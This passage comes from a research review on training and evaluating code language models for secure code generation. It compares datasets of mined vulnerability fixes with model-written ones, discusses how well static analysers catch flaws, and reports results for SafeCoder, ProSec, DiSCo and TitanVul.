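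SafeCoder also eliminated SQL injection from StarCoder2's programs, while LPO on DiSCo did not. He and Vechev's set has more pairs for SQL injection than for any other flaw, so mined pairs seem to work well when there are enough of them.

This comparison can't separate the effect of pair quality from the effects of other differences between the datasets. DiSCo is nearly eight times as large and entirely in Python, the language of the test. Models trained on it learn to explain the security risk before writing code. CodeQL and Bandit also guided GPT-4o's revisions, which gives DiSCo a larger advantage on a test that uses the same two analysers.

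DiSCo's wide coverage of CWEs may matter more than who wrote the pairs. Hasan and colleagues removed every CWE that appears in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval from the dataset and trained StarCoder2 with LPO on the rest. On SecurityEval, 16.6% of the resulting model's programs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% for the original model. Almost nine tenths of the improvement therefore remained, whereas SafeCoder gained only 1.6 points on average on held-out CWEs. The result suggests that training on hundreds of CWEs transfers better than training on 25, although some closely related CWEs probably stayed in the training data and this test did not check whether the programs worked.

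#### An outside test of ProSec

Wu and colleagues compared the complete ProSec and SafeCoder methods with their own. On their security rate weighted by correctness, ProSec scored lower than SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B (11.6% against 17.2%) and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (13.1% against 19.5%). The two were almost equal on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at 20.5% and 20.2%. Both methods scored below the original model in all three cases.

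ProSec training made CodeLlama worse at writing programs that did what the prompt asked on security-sensitive tasks. A language model judged this on CyberSecEval, and the programs' average score fell from 36.3% before training to 13.9% after it. CodeLlama's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, stayed at 26.0%. Xu and colleagues had measured programming ability only on ordinary problems, so they could not have detected this loss.

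### What model-written pairs leave out

A model-written pair usually enters the dataset only if an analyser detects the flaw. Secure-Instruct began with 44 CWEs, but its pairs cover only 25. For the other 19, the models may have failed to write the flaw, or the analysers may have failed to detect it. The secure-only set includes all 44, but an analyser with no rule for a flaw cannot show that the code avoids it.

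Corpora built from CVE records don't have this restriction, because a person found and reported each flaw. SafeCoder's 465 pairs do have it, because CodeQL selected them too. The comparisons above therefore leave out the mined pairs that differ most from model-written ones, and a test scored by CodeQL could not measure what a model learns from those pairs. A fairer test would use a carefully filtered corpus such as PrimeVul or CleanVul and check the results by running attacks.

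The analysers may miss fewer flaws on narrow tasks. Li, Rabbi and colleagues read 291 programs that CodeQL had passed on CWEBench, where each scenario targets a particular weakness, and judged all of them secure. By contrast, CodeQL missed 19 of 21 flaws in the sample of programs for everyday tasks.

Model-written pairs also pass on the habits of the model that wrote them. Hasan and colleagues noticed that some of their trained models added unnecessary `try` blocks and replaced simple functions with complicated wrappers. They acknowledged that the model-written data may not resemble real source code.

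Newer models should write better pairs, but real flaws are still hard for them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and tested six frontier coding agents. The best agent produced code that was both secure and functional on only 25% of the tasks. Repairing a flaw is easier when a report identifies it, as in ProSec, but a person or program must identify it first.

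### Combining the two

Several methods use mined data to choose what a language model writes about. Vul2Safe has a model rewrite PrimeVul's functions. Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and another corpus, and had it imagine other projects where the same flaw could occur. Gemini then wrote programming tasks for those projects, each in a randomly chosen language. This produced 24,000 prompts, which the model being trained answered itself. The prompts are therefore based on real flaws, but the training data contains answers from the model's own distribution instead of tangled commits.

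Liu and colleagues trained separate judges on two datasets, one of 20,641 pairs that a language model had rewritten from ordinary Python commits and one of 41,595 pairs of drafts and revisions. Across four base models and two output formats, each dataset gave the higher security accuracy three times, with two ties. Averaging the weights of the two judges matched or beat both in seven of the eight cases. Most scores were above 90%, and GPT-4o had written the secure half of each test pair, so the test may not predict how well the judges handle real fixes.

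The largest reported gain from mixing mined and generated data comes from Li and colleagues, who built TitanVul. They added 2,500 generated vulnerable samples, 100 for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and the detector UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 0.767 to 0.874. Its accuracy on hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), the rarest of the 25, rose from 0.60 to 0.83. The generator uses four language-model agents. The first invents an application and an attack, the second writes code with the flaw, the third finds and repairs the flaw, and the fourth compares the two versions.

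Part of this gain may come from the detector recognising the generator's style, because the same generator filled the gaps in BenchVul. The merged corpora had only 21 real samples of CWE-798, and BenchVul has 50 pairs for each weakness, so at least 29 of its CWE-798 pairs are generated. The agent that writes the repair also adds comments explaining the original flaw. If these comments stayed in the data, a detector could identify the secure versions without analysing the code. But accuracy rose for nearly all the weaknesses, including some with many real examples, so the generated data probably helped with real code too. Scoring the detector only on BenchVul's real pairs would show how much it helped.
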